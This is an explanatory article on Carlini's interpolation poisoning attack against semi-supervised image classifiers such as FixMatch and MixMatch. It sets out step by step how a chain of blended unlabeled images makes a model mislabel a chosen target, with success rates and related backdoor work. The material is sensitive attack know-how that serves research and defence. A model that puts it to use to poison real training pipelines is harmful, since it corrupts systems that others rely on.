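# Interpolation-based data poisoning and backdoor attacks on semi-supervised learning

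## What does semi-supervised learning do with unlabeled data, and what can an attacker change?

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier (a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes) on a small set of examples labeled with their correct class and a large set of unlabeled ones. The model predicts labels for the unlabeled examples and then trains on those predictions. Unlabeled data often comes from places where anyone can add to it, such as the public web. This allows data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into a training set so that the finished model makes errthat suit the attacker. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) showed that an attacker who adds as few as fifty blended images to the unlabeled set, and changes nothing else, can often choose how the model classifies one particular photograph. Later studies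 used unlabeled images to plant backdoors, which make a model misclassify any input that carries a certain pattern.

Unlabeled data is appealing because it is cheap. A web crawler can collect photographs for almost nothing, but a person has to look at each one to label it, and in some fields that person has to be an expert. *MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of medicine, where a single label can require a slow analysis by several specialists. ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, cost several million dollars by one estimate that Carlini cites.

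Until about 2019, saving on labels meant much lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, a leading older method, Mean Teacher, got 32% of test images wrong when it had only 250 labels. MixMatch cut that to 11%. A year later, *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) reached 5%. Berthelot and colleagues measured 4.2% for a network of the same design that had all 50,000 labels.

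### How guesses become labels

The guessed label is called a pseudo-label. Throughout training, the method runs the current model on unlabeled images and treats its predictions as if they were labels written by a person. It then uses these predictions to update the model's weights, without anyone checking them.

On its own, this would mostly reinforce the model's existing predictions. Consistency regularization makes it more useful by training the model to give the same answer for altered versions of one example. A deer is still a deer if the image is shifted a few pixels to the left or its colours are changed. If the model recognises the deer in the original image, it can use that prediction as a label for learning to recognise the altered one.

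Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, describe why a handful of labels can go so far. Picture every image as a point, and draw a line between two points if altering one image can produce the other. Assume that alterations never change an image's true class. Then no line runs between classes, the points fall into separate clusters, and one labeled image is enough to label its whole cluster, because the label passes along the lines. If P_i is the share of images in cluster i, and someone labels m images at random, the chance that a new image sits in a cluster with no label at all is

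Σ P_i · (1 − P_i)^m

With ten equal clusters and 40 labels, this comes to about 1.5%. With a hundred equal clusters it is 67%, so much depends on whether the alterations are varied enough to keep the clusters from splitting. Real networks are messier than this, but the assumption about lines between classes still matters most, because a chain of blended images from one class to another creates the kind of connection that the theory rules out.

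The choice of labeled images also matters a lot, as this picture suggests. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with one label per class. Median accuracy was 78% when the ten labeled images were typical of their classes, but accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, when they were outliers.

### One training step in FixMatch

FixMatch is the simplest of the methods that Carlini attacked successfully, and most of the later backdoor work uses it or a relative. Each step takes 64 labeled and 448 unlabeled images. The labeled ones go through ordinary supervised training. Each unlabeled image goes through the following:

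1. The program makes a weakly altered copy, flipping it left to right half the time and shifting it by up to 12.5% in each direction. The model gives this copy a probability for every class.
2. The most probable class becomes the pseudo-label, provided its probability reaches the confidence threshold, normally 0.95. If it falls short, the image has no effect in this step.
3. The program makes a strongly altered copy of the same image, with heavy random distortions and a blanked-out patch. Training then pushes the model to give this copy the pseudo-label.

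Written as a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, the unlabeled part is

ℓ_u = (1/448) · Σ 1[max(q) ≥ 0.95] · (−ln p(ŷ | strong copy))

Here q is the list of probabilities for the weak copy, ŷ is the pseudo-label, and the bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise. The full loss is ℓ_s + λ_u · ℓ_u, where ℓ_s is the average loss on the labeled images and the weight λ_u is 1.

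For example, a model might give the weak copy of an unlabeled deer photograph probabilities of 0.97 for "deer", 0.02 for "horse" and 0.01 for all other classes combined. Since 0.97 is above the threshold, "deer" becomes the pseudo-label. If the model gives the strong copy 0.60 for "deer" and 0.30 for "horse", the image's loss is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51, and the update adjusts the weights to raise the strong copy's probability of "deer". When that probability reaches 0.80, the loss is about 0.22. If the weak copy had scored only 0.90 for "deer", below the threshold, the loss would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the image in that training step.

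If the model wrongly gives the weak copy of this deer 0.96 for "horse", then "horse" becomes the pseudo-label. The loss on the strong copy is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20, and the update pushes the model towards calling the deer a horse. The formula doesn't include the true class, so the calculation is the same as when the model is right. Wrong pseudo-labels therefore reinforce the errors that produced them, which researchers call confirmation bias. An attacker tries to cause this deliberately.

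The threshold is meant to limit such errors. Early in training, few predictions reach 0.95, so the labeled images dominate, and unlabeled images join in as confidence grows. Sohn and colleagues found that 0.95 gave the lowest error, 0.97 and 0.99 were nearly as good, and a low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points. How strongly the two copies of each image are altered matters even more. With strong alteration on both copies, training diverged. With weak alteration on both, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. The threshold does help with accidental errors, but it filters only by confidence, so a wrong prediction can still pass if the model's confidence is high enough.

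MixMatch and UDA (Unsupervised Data Augmentation, the method of Xie and colleagues) also train on guessed labels. MixMatch has no threshold. It averages the model's predictions over two weakly altered copies of an image, then sharpens the average, so that a 70–30 split between two classes becomes roughly 84–16. It also trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. Carlini's attack uses blended images too. UDA is closer to FixMatch because it uses strong alterations and a threshold, but its target is a sharpened set of probabilities instead of a single class. Carlini gives UDA's threshold as 0.95, while Xie and colleagues report 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset SVHN.

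### What has replaced these methods

All three methods date from 2019 and 2020 and have since been superseded, though FixMatch survives as a baseline and a building block. Its direct successors mostly change the threshold. FlexMatch sets one per class and lowers it for classes that are hard to learn (*Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*, 2026). In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still build on FixMatch, FlexMatch, FreeMatch, OTMatch and RegMixMatch. On CIFAR-100, a harder benchmark with a hundred classes, they measured an error of 53% for FixMatch and 38% for FreeMatch with one label per class.

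The larger change is that people now usually start from a vision foundation model such as CLIP or DINOv2, which has already learned from millions of images, and adapt it to the task rather than start from an untrained network. This has made the old benchmarks fairly easy. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) got 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training one simple layer on top of an unchanged DINOv2.

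It has also weakened the case for the older methods. Across twelve harder settings, Zhang and colleagues found that lightly adjusting CLIP on the labeled images alone gave an average accuracy of 55.7%, while adding the unlabeled images through FixMatch gave 53.7%. Their own method, which averages pseudo-labels from several adjusted models, reached 60.5%. Pseudo-labeling can therefore still improve accuracy when it is done differently from FixMatch. Zhang and colleagues' method has no threshold, so it trains on every unlabeled image, including any that an attacker put there.

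The standard methods are similar in late 2026. *AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) treats FixMatch and SoftMatch (which weights pseudo-labels by confidence) as standard, and FineSSL and V-PET as the methods made for foundation models. In the same paper, AI agents wrote new training programs, and the best of these beat every human-made method in 8 of 12 settings. However, the best program was chosen by test score, which a real user with few labels would not have.

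Applied work uses the same mix. *μMatch* (2026) applies Mean Teacher, FixMatch and the newer UniMatch v2 to microscope images. *FUGC* (2026) is a cervical ultrasound benchmark with 50 labeled and 450 unlabeled images, where entrants combined UniMatch v2 with DINOv2. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (2025) trains safety classifiers with FixMatch and a variant, MarginMatch.

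### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker wants. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants the model to perform badly on everything. Carlini gives the example of a spam filter that attackers reduced to chance by altering 1% of its training data. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to assign a desired label to one chosen input, the target image x*, and to behave normally otherwise. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker picks a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corners of a picture, and wants the model to assign the desired label to any image with that trigger.

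In ordinary supervised learning, the crude way to do the second or third of these jobs is to add an image with a false label, but a reviewer who compares images with labels can spot it. Clean-label attacks avoid this by adding only images whose labels look right. Unlabeled data has no label to falsify, so the attacker has to choose pixels that will lead the model to assign the false label itself.

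### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in this literature uploads images and hopes that the victim's crawler collects them, but cannot set labels, edit the training code or alter the finished weights. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) describes the difficulties this creates. A poisoned image's pseudo-label can change as the model changes, and the image has no effect on training until the model classifies it confidently. A trigger also has to survive the random alterations made to images during training.

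Studies make different assumptions about how much the attacker knows. Carlini's basic attacker knows the type of network, the training algorithm and some of the labeled images, and can add images equal to less than 1% of the original unlabeled set. Knowing a labeled image is the strongest of these assumptions, and Carlini also tests an attack without it. Connor and Emanuele's attacker doesn't know the network's architecture and needs only a limited number of images from the relevant classes. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, assume even less. Their attacker knows the classes and the learning algorithm, but not the architecture or the distribution of the training data.

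Carlini argues that a victim who inspects every unlabeled image closely might as well label it, which removes the reason to use semi-supervised learning. This seems right about close inspection, but the argument is weaker against a quick check. Reading a medical scan may take a doctor, but anyone can throw out a picture that obviously isn't a scan, as Carlini acknowledges. Poisoned images therefore need to pass a quick check if the victim does one.

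### How the studies measure success

"Attack success rate" has two meanings here, and the two rates can't be compared directly. For a targeted attack, it is the share of training runs in which the target image gets the desired label. Each run trains a whole model and gives one success or failure. A single FixMatch run took 20 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10, so Carlini usually made eight runs per setting, which means one extra failure lowers the rate by 12.5 points. For a backdoor attack, it is the share of test images from other classes that get the desired label when they carry the trigger, which can be measured over thousands of images with one trained model.

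Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. An attacker wants it to stay the same, since a sudden drop would alert the victim.

Experiments repeatedly use three datasets, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and experimenters make it semi-supervised by discarding nearly all the labels. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Berthelot and colleagues count 73,257 training images, while Carlini counts 604,388 by including the dataset's large supplementary set. STL-10 comes closest to real use. It has 5,000 labeled images, which experimenters use in portions of 1,000, and 100,000 unlabeled images from a slightly different mix, some of which belong to none of its ten classes.

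Carlini states the poisoning rate as a share of the unlabeled set, while Connor and Emanuele state it as a share of all training data. The two are nearly equal because so few examples are labeled. But the same rate can mean very different amounts of work for the attacker on different datasets, since 0.1% of the unlabeled set is about 50 images on CIFAR-10, 100 on STL-10 and 600 on the larger SVHN.

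## How can a series of blended images give one chosen image the wrong label?

The attack, which Carlini calls Interpolation Consistency Poisoning, connects the target image to a labeled image of another class through a chain of blended images. Suppose the target image x* is a photo of a deer, and the attacker wants the trained model to classify it as a bird. Since the attacker can't set labels, the chain has to cause the model to give x* that label.

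### Building the path

The attacker works in four steps:

1. Choose a source image x′ that already has the desired label. Here it is a bird photograph from the victim's labeled set.
2. Choose N values of the blend ratio α between 0 and 1, including both 0 and 1.
3. For each value, compute the blend x_α = x′ · (1 − α) + x* · α.
4. Put all N images where the victim's crawler will collect them as unlabeled data.

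The formula applies to each pixel separately. If a pixel has brightness 200 in the bird photograph and 40 in the deer photograph, it has brightness 160 at α = 0.25, 120 at α = 0.5 and 80 at α = 0.75. At α = 0 the blend is simply the bird, and at α = 1 it is the deer, so the unaltered target image is itself one of the poisoned images. With 50 evenly spaced images, α rises by about 0.02 from one to the next, and no pixel changes by more than about 5 brightness levels out of 255. Neighbouring images therefore look almost identical, although the two ends of the path show different animals. (In most experiments the images sit somewhat closer together near the source.)

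For the first step, the attacker must know one of the victim's labeled images. Carlini suggests finding one through an ordinary data leak, a test of whether an existing model was trained on a given image, or an attack that extracts training examples from a model.

Blends from the middle of the path look like double exposures, which a person could spot and throw out. But in principle, the attack should work with any rule that changes x′ smoothly into x*. Carlini also tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a list of numbers z into a realistic picture. Gradual changes to the numbers change what the picture shows, for example by turning a face from left to right. The attacker looks for lists z′ and z* that reproduce the bird and the deer as closely as possible, then generates the pictures G((1 − α)z′ + αz*). Because the generator rarely reproduces a photograph exactly,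 a short pixel blend at each end joins the real photograph to its generated copy. This path is less direct than a straight blend, but the attack still usually worked.

### Why the label spreads

The attack uses the same process that makes semi-supervised learning work on clean data. The model first learns its few labeled images, then begins to give the same labels to images close to them. According to Carlini, this happens because a small change to an image usually changes a network's output only a little, and because training on altered copies strengthens this tendency. Adversarial examples are exceptions, in which a tiny, carefully computed change flips the model's answer. The attack can rely on the usual case because its blended images aren't computed to cause a flip.

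Suppose that partway through FixMatch training, the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.99 for the source, 0.97 for the first blend and 0.93 for the second. The first blend passes the confidence threshold of 0.95, so the model trains on it with "bird" as its pseudo-label. The second blend falls short and has no effect yet. But it is nearly the same picture as the first, so training on the first also raises the probability of "bird" for the second. Once the second blend passes 0.95, the model trains on it too, which raises the probability for the third.

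Nothing in the loss stops this as the images change. Around α = 0.5 a blend has no real class, and later blends look more and more like a deer. But at each step the model only has to extend the label to an image slightly different from one it has already learned. At α = 1, the model gives the pseudo-label "bird" to an ordinary photograph of a deer.

The attack also affects the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes from one class to another. *Interpolation Consistency Training for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Verma, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2019) explains that consistency regularization favours a boundary through regions with few training images. A boundary through a crowded region would give different answers for very similar images. The boundary between the birds and the deer therefore normally settles in a sparse region between them. The attacker's blends form a path straight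 across this region. Any boundary that cuts the path now separates two nearly identical training images, so training tends to push the boundary along the path. In Carlini's drawing of a successful attack, the boundary bends around the whole path, with the target image on the wrong side.

The names are easy to confuse, but Interpolation Consistency Training is a training method and not an attack. The program that trains the model blends pairs of unlabeled images and teaches the model to blend its predictions in the same proportion:

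f(λu₁ + (1 − λ)u₂) ≈ λf′(u₁) + (1 − λ)f′(u₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two images, λ is the mixing weight, f is the model, and f′ is a slowly updated average of its earlier versions. If f′ classifies one image as a bird and the other as a deer, f is trained to predict half bird and half deer for an equal blend. FixMatch has no such rule, so it assigns a blend in the unlabeled set one class or none. Verma and colleagues chose blends because blends tend to fall in the sparse regions between classes, which also makes them useful to an attacker.

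Supervised training keeps teaching the model that the source image x′ is a bird, but gives it no label for x*. Without the label on x′, the boundary could in theory move the other way, and the model would classify the whole path, including the bird, as "deer".

Carlini also tested paths that started from an image outside the labeled set. The two ends still received the same label in every run, but it was rarely the one the attacker wanted, and most often it matched neither end. A blend in the middle had happened to pass the confidence threshold first with an unrelated label, which then spread in both directions. The attacker therefore needs a labeled source image to control which label spreads along the path.

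### Why a single poisoned image fails

The attack fails if the attacker uploads only the target image, or only one blend from close to the boundary, although this would take far fewer images. Carlini illustrates why with a sketch of two classes. The lone image lies near examples of its true class, so the model gives it the correct pseudo-label, the boundary hardly moves, and the image is, if anything, useful for training.

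Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove a more general result about when training on pseudo-labels corrects mistakes. They count two images as neighbours if small changes or the usual alterations can make them overlap. Their first condition, expansion, says that any small group of images within a class has a larger group of neighbours in that class. If V is the group, N(V) its neighbourhood and P_i(V) the share of class i that it makes up, then for every V up to a certain size

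P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c · P_i(V), 1}, with c > 1

The second condition, separation, is that few neighbouring pairs come from different classes. When both conditions hold, a small group of mislabeled deer has enough correctly labeled deer around it for consistency regularization to correct their labels.

Wei and colleagues don't discuss attackers, but their conditions fit both outcomes. A single poisoned image among the deer is a small group with correctly labeled neighbours, so training corrects its label. Along a path of blends, the closest neighbours of each image are other blends. Once those are labeled "bird", the label of the deer photograph at the end differs from its neighbours' labels, and the same process changes it to "bird".

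Their guarantee also offers little protection against an attack on one image, because it concerns average accuracy and allows a small share of neighbouring pairs to cross between classes. Fifty blends among 50,000 images would add about 0.1% to that share. Average accuracy could stay almost the same while the attacker's target image gets the wrong label.

They also observe that ordinary training images lie so far apart that their neighbourhoods don't overlap, and that expansion holds only for the full population of possible images. The network has to fill in the large gaps between ordinary examples, but an attacker's path has no such gaps, which helps explain why so few images can have this effect. The spacing may also be why "bird" doesn't spread from the target to every other deer, since the next deer photograph is much further away than the last blend and other deer images influence its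 label. In Carlini's experiments, accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same.

### A toy example on a line

In this illustration, the source is at position 0 on a line and has the label "bird". The target is at position 1 and has no label. A label can pass from one point to another only if they are less than 0.05 apart.

| Points added between source and target | Widest gap | How far "bird" spreads |
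|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | Stays at the source |
| One, at 0.5 | 0.50 | Stays at the source |
| 19, evenly spaced | 0.050 | Stays at the source |
| 20, evenly spaced | 0.048 | Reaches the target |
| The same 20 with the tenth removed | 0.095 | Stops at 0.43 |

Twenty points leave 21 gaps of 1/21 each, just narrow enough for the label to spread across each in turn. Removing one point near the middle leaves a gap too wide for the label to cross, so the ten points beyond it are useless even though 19 of the 20 points remain.

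The example also shows why building several paths doesn't help. If an attacker divides the 20 points between two sources, each path has gaps of 1/11, or about 0.09, and both fail. In Carlini's experiments, using all the poisoned images on one path always worked better than dividing the same number among several, although he had hoped that extra paths would serve as backups in case one broke.

Real training has no fixed cutoff, because the influence of one image on another depends on the network and changes as the network learns. A second copy of a point on the line would have no effect, but Carlini found that inserting the same image twice worked better than inserting it once, because the model trains on it twice as often. A real target is also harder to mislabel than the toy one, which has no correct label. A deer photograph, for example, resembles other deer, which the model is learning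 to recognise at the same time.

### The idea came from attacks on clustering

The rule in the toy example resembles single-linkage clustering, an older method for sorting data into groups without labels. The method starts with every point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the distance between their nearest members, and merging stops once the remaining distances exceed a cutoff. If two large groups are 0.8 apart and the cutoff is 0.5, they stay separate. But if an attacker adds one point halfway between their nearest members, that point is 0.4 from each group, and everything merges into one group.

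Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, call such a point a bridge and credit the idea to earlier work by Dutrisac and Skillicorn. When there are k groups, their attacker considers k − 1 places for a bridge, one on each of the shortest links between groups, and picks the one that should disrupt the result most. In their test on images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6, adding 0.2% of poisoned data raised the number of groups from three to 100, the most that the experiment allowed. The bridges mostly broke the original groups into pieces and hardly ever merged different digits.

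Merging worked much better in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014), which targeted Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malicious programs by what they do when they run. On the tool's original data, injecting 2% attack samples reduced 40 groups to 5, and injecting 5% left a single group. Random samples had almost no effect, because each one landed far from everything else and formed its own group.

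On a newer collection of malware, the bridges merged some groups but then could not merge any more. The attacker could only add behaviours to existing programs, so the best available bridge was sometimes too far from the groups it was meant to join. The wide gap on the line caused the same failure.

The closest forerunner of Carlini's attack is another experiment in the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues. The attacker wanted images of the digit 3 to be grouped with the 6s, and moved each 3 in a straight line towards the nearest 6. The formula, a + α(d − a), is the same blend in different notation, where a is the 3 and d is the 6. At intermediate distances, some of the altered 3s connected the rest to the 6s. When the attacker moved the 3s further, the two groups separated again because no images were left between them. The paper suggests that a smarter attacker could alter a few images and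 use them to connect all the unaltered ones, but leaves this to future work.

The idea became more precise in semi-supervised learning. A bridge between clusters merges two whole groups, and neither has a label to pass to the other. A path of blended images that starts at a labeled image carries that image's label towards a chosen target, and the model can still label the rest of the target's class as before.

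The attack is also harder to plan against a neural network than against clustering. Single-linkage clustering uses a fixed distance, so one well-placed point can be enough, and an attacker who knows the data can rerun the clustering to test each candidate. In a neural network, the effect of one image on another changes throughout training. The 2013 attack on clustering also relied on trial and rules of thumb, so Carlini slightly overstates the difference in saying that attackers can work out near-optimal attacks on clustering by analysis. But a trial takes far more computation when it means training a whole network, so Carlini looked for paths that work in general and did not optimise each one.

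### What happens during training

If this account is correct, the model's confidence in the desired label should rise over time for each poisoned image, and the images should take on that label in order, starting from the source. Carlini tested both predictions by saving the model's output for every poisoned image after each epoch, a fixed stretch of training that is traditionally one pass through the data.

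In the FixMatch run shown in the paper, all the poisoned images started with a probability of about 10% for the desired class, as expected from an untrained model with ten classes. After about ten epochs, the model had learned the source. The label then spread to the nearby blends, including the one at α = 0.25, and continued along the path. The model's prediction for the target image began to change near epoch 80. By the end of training, the model gave every poisoned image the desired label.

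So the model took about ten epochs to learn the source, and the label took another 70 or so to reach the target. This supports the explanation better than a final success rate could, because it shows the intermediate steps. If the model had memorised the target with a wrong label, we would not expect the blends to change in order first. But this is only one run, and the epochs may well differ for other images and settings.

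More evidence for this mechanism comes from an experiment with a model that had already trained on half of the unlabeled data. The attacker, who knew the model's weights, could search for the smallest change to the target image that made the model give the desired label. The altered image then served as the source. Because it was very close to the target, the label had only a short distance to spread, and the model's prediction for the target changed very quickly once training resumed. Carlini's detection method also relies on the blends influencing one another, and it identified the poisoned images in other runs and with MixMatch.

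### Runs that stall

Sometimes the attack fails because the desired label spreads only part of the way to the chosen image. The model learns the source correctly and gives the desired label to every blend up to some value of α, but the images beyond that point keep a different label. Carlini reports that the spread can stop even at α = 0.9, close to the chosen image. After a certain point in training, the predictions stop changing, so more training doesn't help.

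When Carlini placed very few blends near the target, the label usually spread to about α = 0.9 and stopped, because the last images were too far apart for consistency regularization to carry it further. The label also sometimes stopped before reaching the target with the spacing that worked best, and Carlini could not explain why.

Wide gaps between the values of α may explain some of the stalled runs. Carlini describes drawing these values at random, which spaces them unevenly. If 48 values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average gap is about 0.02, but the widest is typically about 0.09. The paper doesn't compare the stalled runs with the gaps in their paths, so this explanation is only a guess.

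A stalled path stays stalled because further training strengthens the pseudo-labels on both sides of the break. The blends on one side have confident pseudo-labels of "bird", and those on the other may have equally confident pseudo-labels of "deer". This is confirmation bias again, but some of it now helps the victim. It doesn't explain why the label stops at 0.9 in one run and reaches the target in another.

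## How often does the attack work, and what does success depend on?

Carlini's attack gave the target image the desired label in 67% of runs when the blended images equalled 0.1% of the unlabeled set, and in 91% of runs when they equalled 0.5%. These averages cover three datasets and the three most accurate learning methods of the time, with eight runs per combination, one for each of eight randomly chosen pairs of source and target images.

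The table shows how many of the eight runs succeeded. The models had 40 labeled examples on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 1,000 on STL-10. Carlini left out UDA on STL-10 because UDA's developers hadn't shown that it works there.

| Method and dataset | 0.1% of the unlabeled set | 0.2% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| FixMatch, SVHN | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| FixMatch, STL-10 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
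| UDA, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| UDA, SVHN | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| MixMatch, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| MixMatch, SVHN | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| MixMatch, STL-10 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| All runs | 43 of 64 | 52 of 64 | 58 of 64 |

Each cell in the table is very noisy because it covers only eight runs. An attack that really works half the time will still succeed in six or more of eight runs about one time in seven. With 40 labels and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack on MixMatch on SVHN succeeds in 4 of 8 runs in this table and 6 of 8 in a second table, which varies the number of labels. The two tables have identical scores for the five other settings they share, so Carlini probably reported the same runs twice and either repeated the sixth experiment or made an error. If he repeated it, the measured success rate changed by 25 percentage points with the same set-up.

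The averages over 64 runs are steadier, though not as steady as they would be if the runs were independent. Carlini used the same random images throughout each table, which makes comparisons between cells fairer but means that the 64 runs apparently cover only 24 pairs of images, eight for each dataset. This matters because a larger experiment showed that some images are far easier to attack than others.

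Success seems to depend more on the share of poisoned images than on their number. At 0.1%, the attacker adds about 50 blends on CIFAR-10 and about 600 on SVHN, yet the attack succeeded in 17 of 24 runs on CIFAR-10 and 16 of 24 on SVHN. If only the closeness of neighbouring blends mattered, SVHN should have been much easier to attack. A likely reason it wasn't is that the share determines how often the model trains on poisoned images. A FixMatch step uses 448 unlabeled images, so at 0.1% it contains on average less than half a poisoned image, whatever the size of the dataset. With 600 blends instead of 50, each blend therefore appears a twelfth as often. This explanation is only plausible, because the datasets differ in other ways too.

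The SVHN results also show that wide gaps in the path can't explain every failure. At 0.5% poisoning, the path has about 3,000 blends, and even with randomly drawn blend ratios the widest gap should be well under 0.01. The attack still failed in two of eight runs against UDA and three of eight against MixMatch.

### Easy and hard images

To find out how much the choice of images matters, Carlini trained another 1,600 FixMatch models on CIFAR-10. He took 40 source images from the training set and 40 target images from the test set, both with four per class, and tried every pair once. Full runs would have taken 20 GPU-hours each, or 32,000 in total, so he removed half of the unlabeled images and trained for a quarter of the usual number of epochs. The attack succeeded in 51% of these runs.

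Carlini attributes the lower rate to the reduced training, which is reasonable because the label took about 80 epochs to reach the target in the run he tracked epoch by epoch. The smaller dataset may also have contributed, because keeping the poisoning rate at 0.1% of a halved set leaves about 25 blends and doubles the gaps between them. The 51% is therefore a poor guide to how well the full attack works, and the experiment is more useful for comparing images.

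The desired label made a large difference to the success rate, while the target's true class hardly mattered. Attacks aiming for "bird" or "cat" succeeded in about 85% of runs, while those aiming for "horse" succeeded in 25%. Each of these rates covers 160 runs but only four source images, so it is unclear whether horses in general make poor sources or only these four did.

The second possibility is a real one because single images differed so much. Some sources could poison almost any target, others could poison almost none, and some targets resisted nearly every source. Carlini tried several times to explain these differences and failed. He also knows no way to tell good sources from bad ones without training models. An attacker with enough computing power could do that in advance, and it may be worth the effort. When Carlini also let the attacker add one correctly labeled poisoned image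 to the labeled set, none of the variants he tried worked better than picking a good source.

Research on ordinary supervised learning partly explains how success depends on the target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied gradient matching, a clean-label attack. It makes small changes to correctly labeled training images so that training on them shifts the model roughly as training on the mislabeled target would. They attacked 100 aeroplane photographs from CIFAR-10, aiming for each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with eight runs per attack and 1% of the training data poisoned. The average success rate was 79%, but few attacks were close to that average. About 59% of the attacks worked in all eight runs, and 17% worked in fewer than 40% of runs.

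Xu and colleagues suspected that images which a model finds easy to classify are hard to poison. To measure ease, they trained 100 models on clean data for 40 epochs each and checked the prediction for every test image after every epoch:

EPA = (1/MN) · Σ_m Σ_n 1[f_{m,n}(x*) = y]

Here M is the number of models, N the number of epochs, f_{m,n} the m-th model after epoch n, and y the true class of x*. The bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. An image that the models classify correctly in 3,600 of the 4,000 checks has an ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) of 0.9.

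The prediction mostly held on CIFAR-10. Among aeroplanes, the attack succeeded in 47% of runs on the 50 images with the highest EPA and 94% of runs on the 50 with the lowest. It succeeded 22% of the time on one photograph of a car with an EPA of 0.999, and 90% of the time on another with an EPA of 0.68. The model's confidence at the end of training was no use as a substitute for EPA. Two groups of aeroplanes both had final confidence above 99.8%, but the attack succeeded in 47% of runs on the group with the higher EPA and 91% of runs on the other.

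Part of the gap is unrelated to poisoning, because the clean model already gave the desired label in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and desired label. Xu and colleagues excluded these combinations from a later analysis of desired labels but do not mention excluding them from the comparison by EPA. The link was also weak among 200 randomly chosen images of one class (a correlation of −0.14 for gradient matching). It did not hold on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, perhaps because the models had learned that dataset poorly.

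Still, a similar effect would make sense for blended images. If FixMatch classifies a deer photograph correctly and confidently from early on, it already has a firm pseudo-label of "deer" when the "bird" label reaches it along the path. A deer photograph that the model is unsure about has no pseudo-label yet, so it should be easier to attack. Computing EPA for Carlini's 40 targets would be an easy way to test this.

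Carlini notes that clean-label attacks on supervised learning needed to poison 1% of the data, ten times the share that his attack needs. But Xu and colleagues, using gradient matching, poisoned only 0.1% of the training set and recorded success rates of 26% on the dog photographs with the highest EPA and 66% on those with the lowest. Dogs are among the easier targets, and the attacker in these experiments knows the whole training set, so poisoning unlabeled data is probably still easier, though the advantage looks smaller than a factor of ten.

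### More labels protect some methods

If the attack exploits guessed labels, giving the model more real labels should weaken the attack. Carlini tested this at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, again with eight runs per setting.

| Method and dataset | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| UDA, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| MixMatch, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
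| FixMatch, SVHN | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| UDA, SVHN | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| MixMatch, SVHN | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| All runs | 35 of 48 | 30 of 48 | 26 of 48 |

The totals fall steadily, but nearly all of the decline comes from the rows for UDA and MixMatch on CIFAR-10. Attacks on these two succeeded in 10 of 16 runs with 40 labels and 3 of 16 with 4,000, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce. In the other four rows combined, successes went from 25 of 32 to 23 of 32. For a victim using FixMatch, a hundred times as many labels would have given no measurable protection.

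Carlini's explanation is that a model with more labels has less to guess. Extra labeled deer would also give the target more neighbours with fixed labels. Neither point explains why FixMatch gained nothing, or why 4,000 labels helped so little on SVHN. The small effect on SVHN may be partly because 4,000 labels cover less than 1% of its images, compared with 8% on CIFAR-10.

### Are more accurate methods easier to attack?

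Carlini claims that better learning methods are more vulnerable to the attack. He compared seven methods on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and a poisoning rate of 0.2%, training ten models for each point in the comparison. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch. The other four methods were older: Virtual Adversarial Training, Mean Teacher, Pseudo Labels and the Pi Model. Carlini trained them to the best accuracy he could get, roughly 60%, and the attack rarely succeeded against them and never against Mean Teacher.

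Old and new methods differ in many ways besides accuracy, so this comparison can't show whether higher accuracy itself makes a method more vulnerable. Carlini couldn't make the old methods more accurate, so he lowered the accuracy of FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch to between 70% and 80% by training them for fewer steps on a slightly smaller network. The attack then succeeded less often, and he describes a clear relationship between accuracy and vulnerability. He concludes that progress in training methods will probably make the problem worse.

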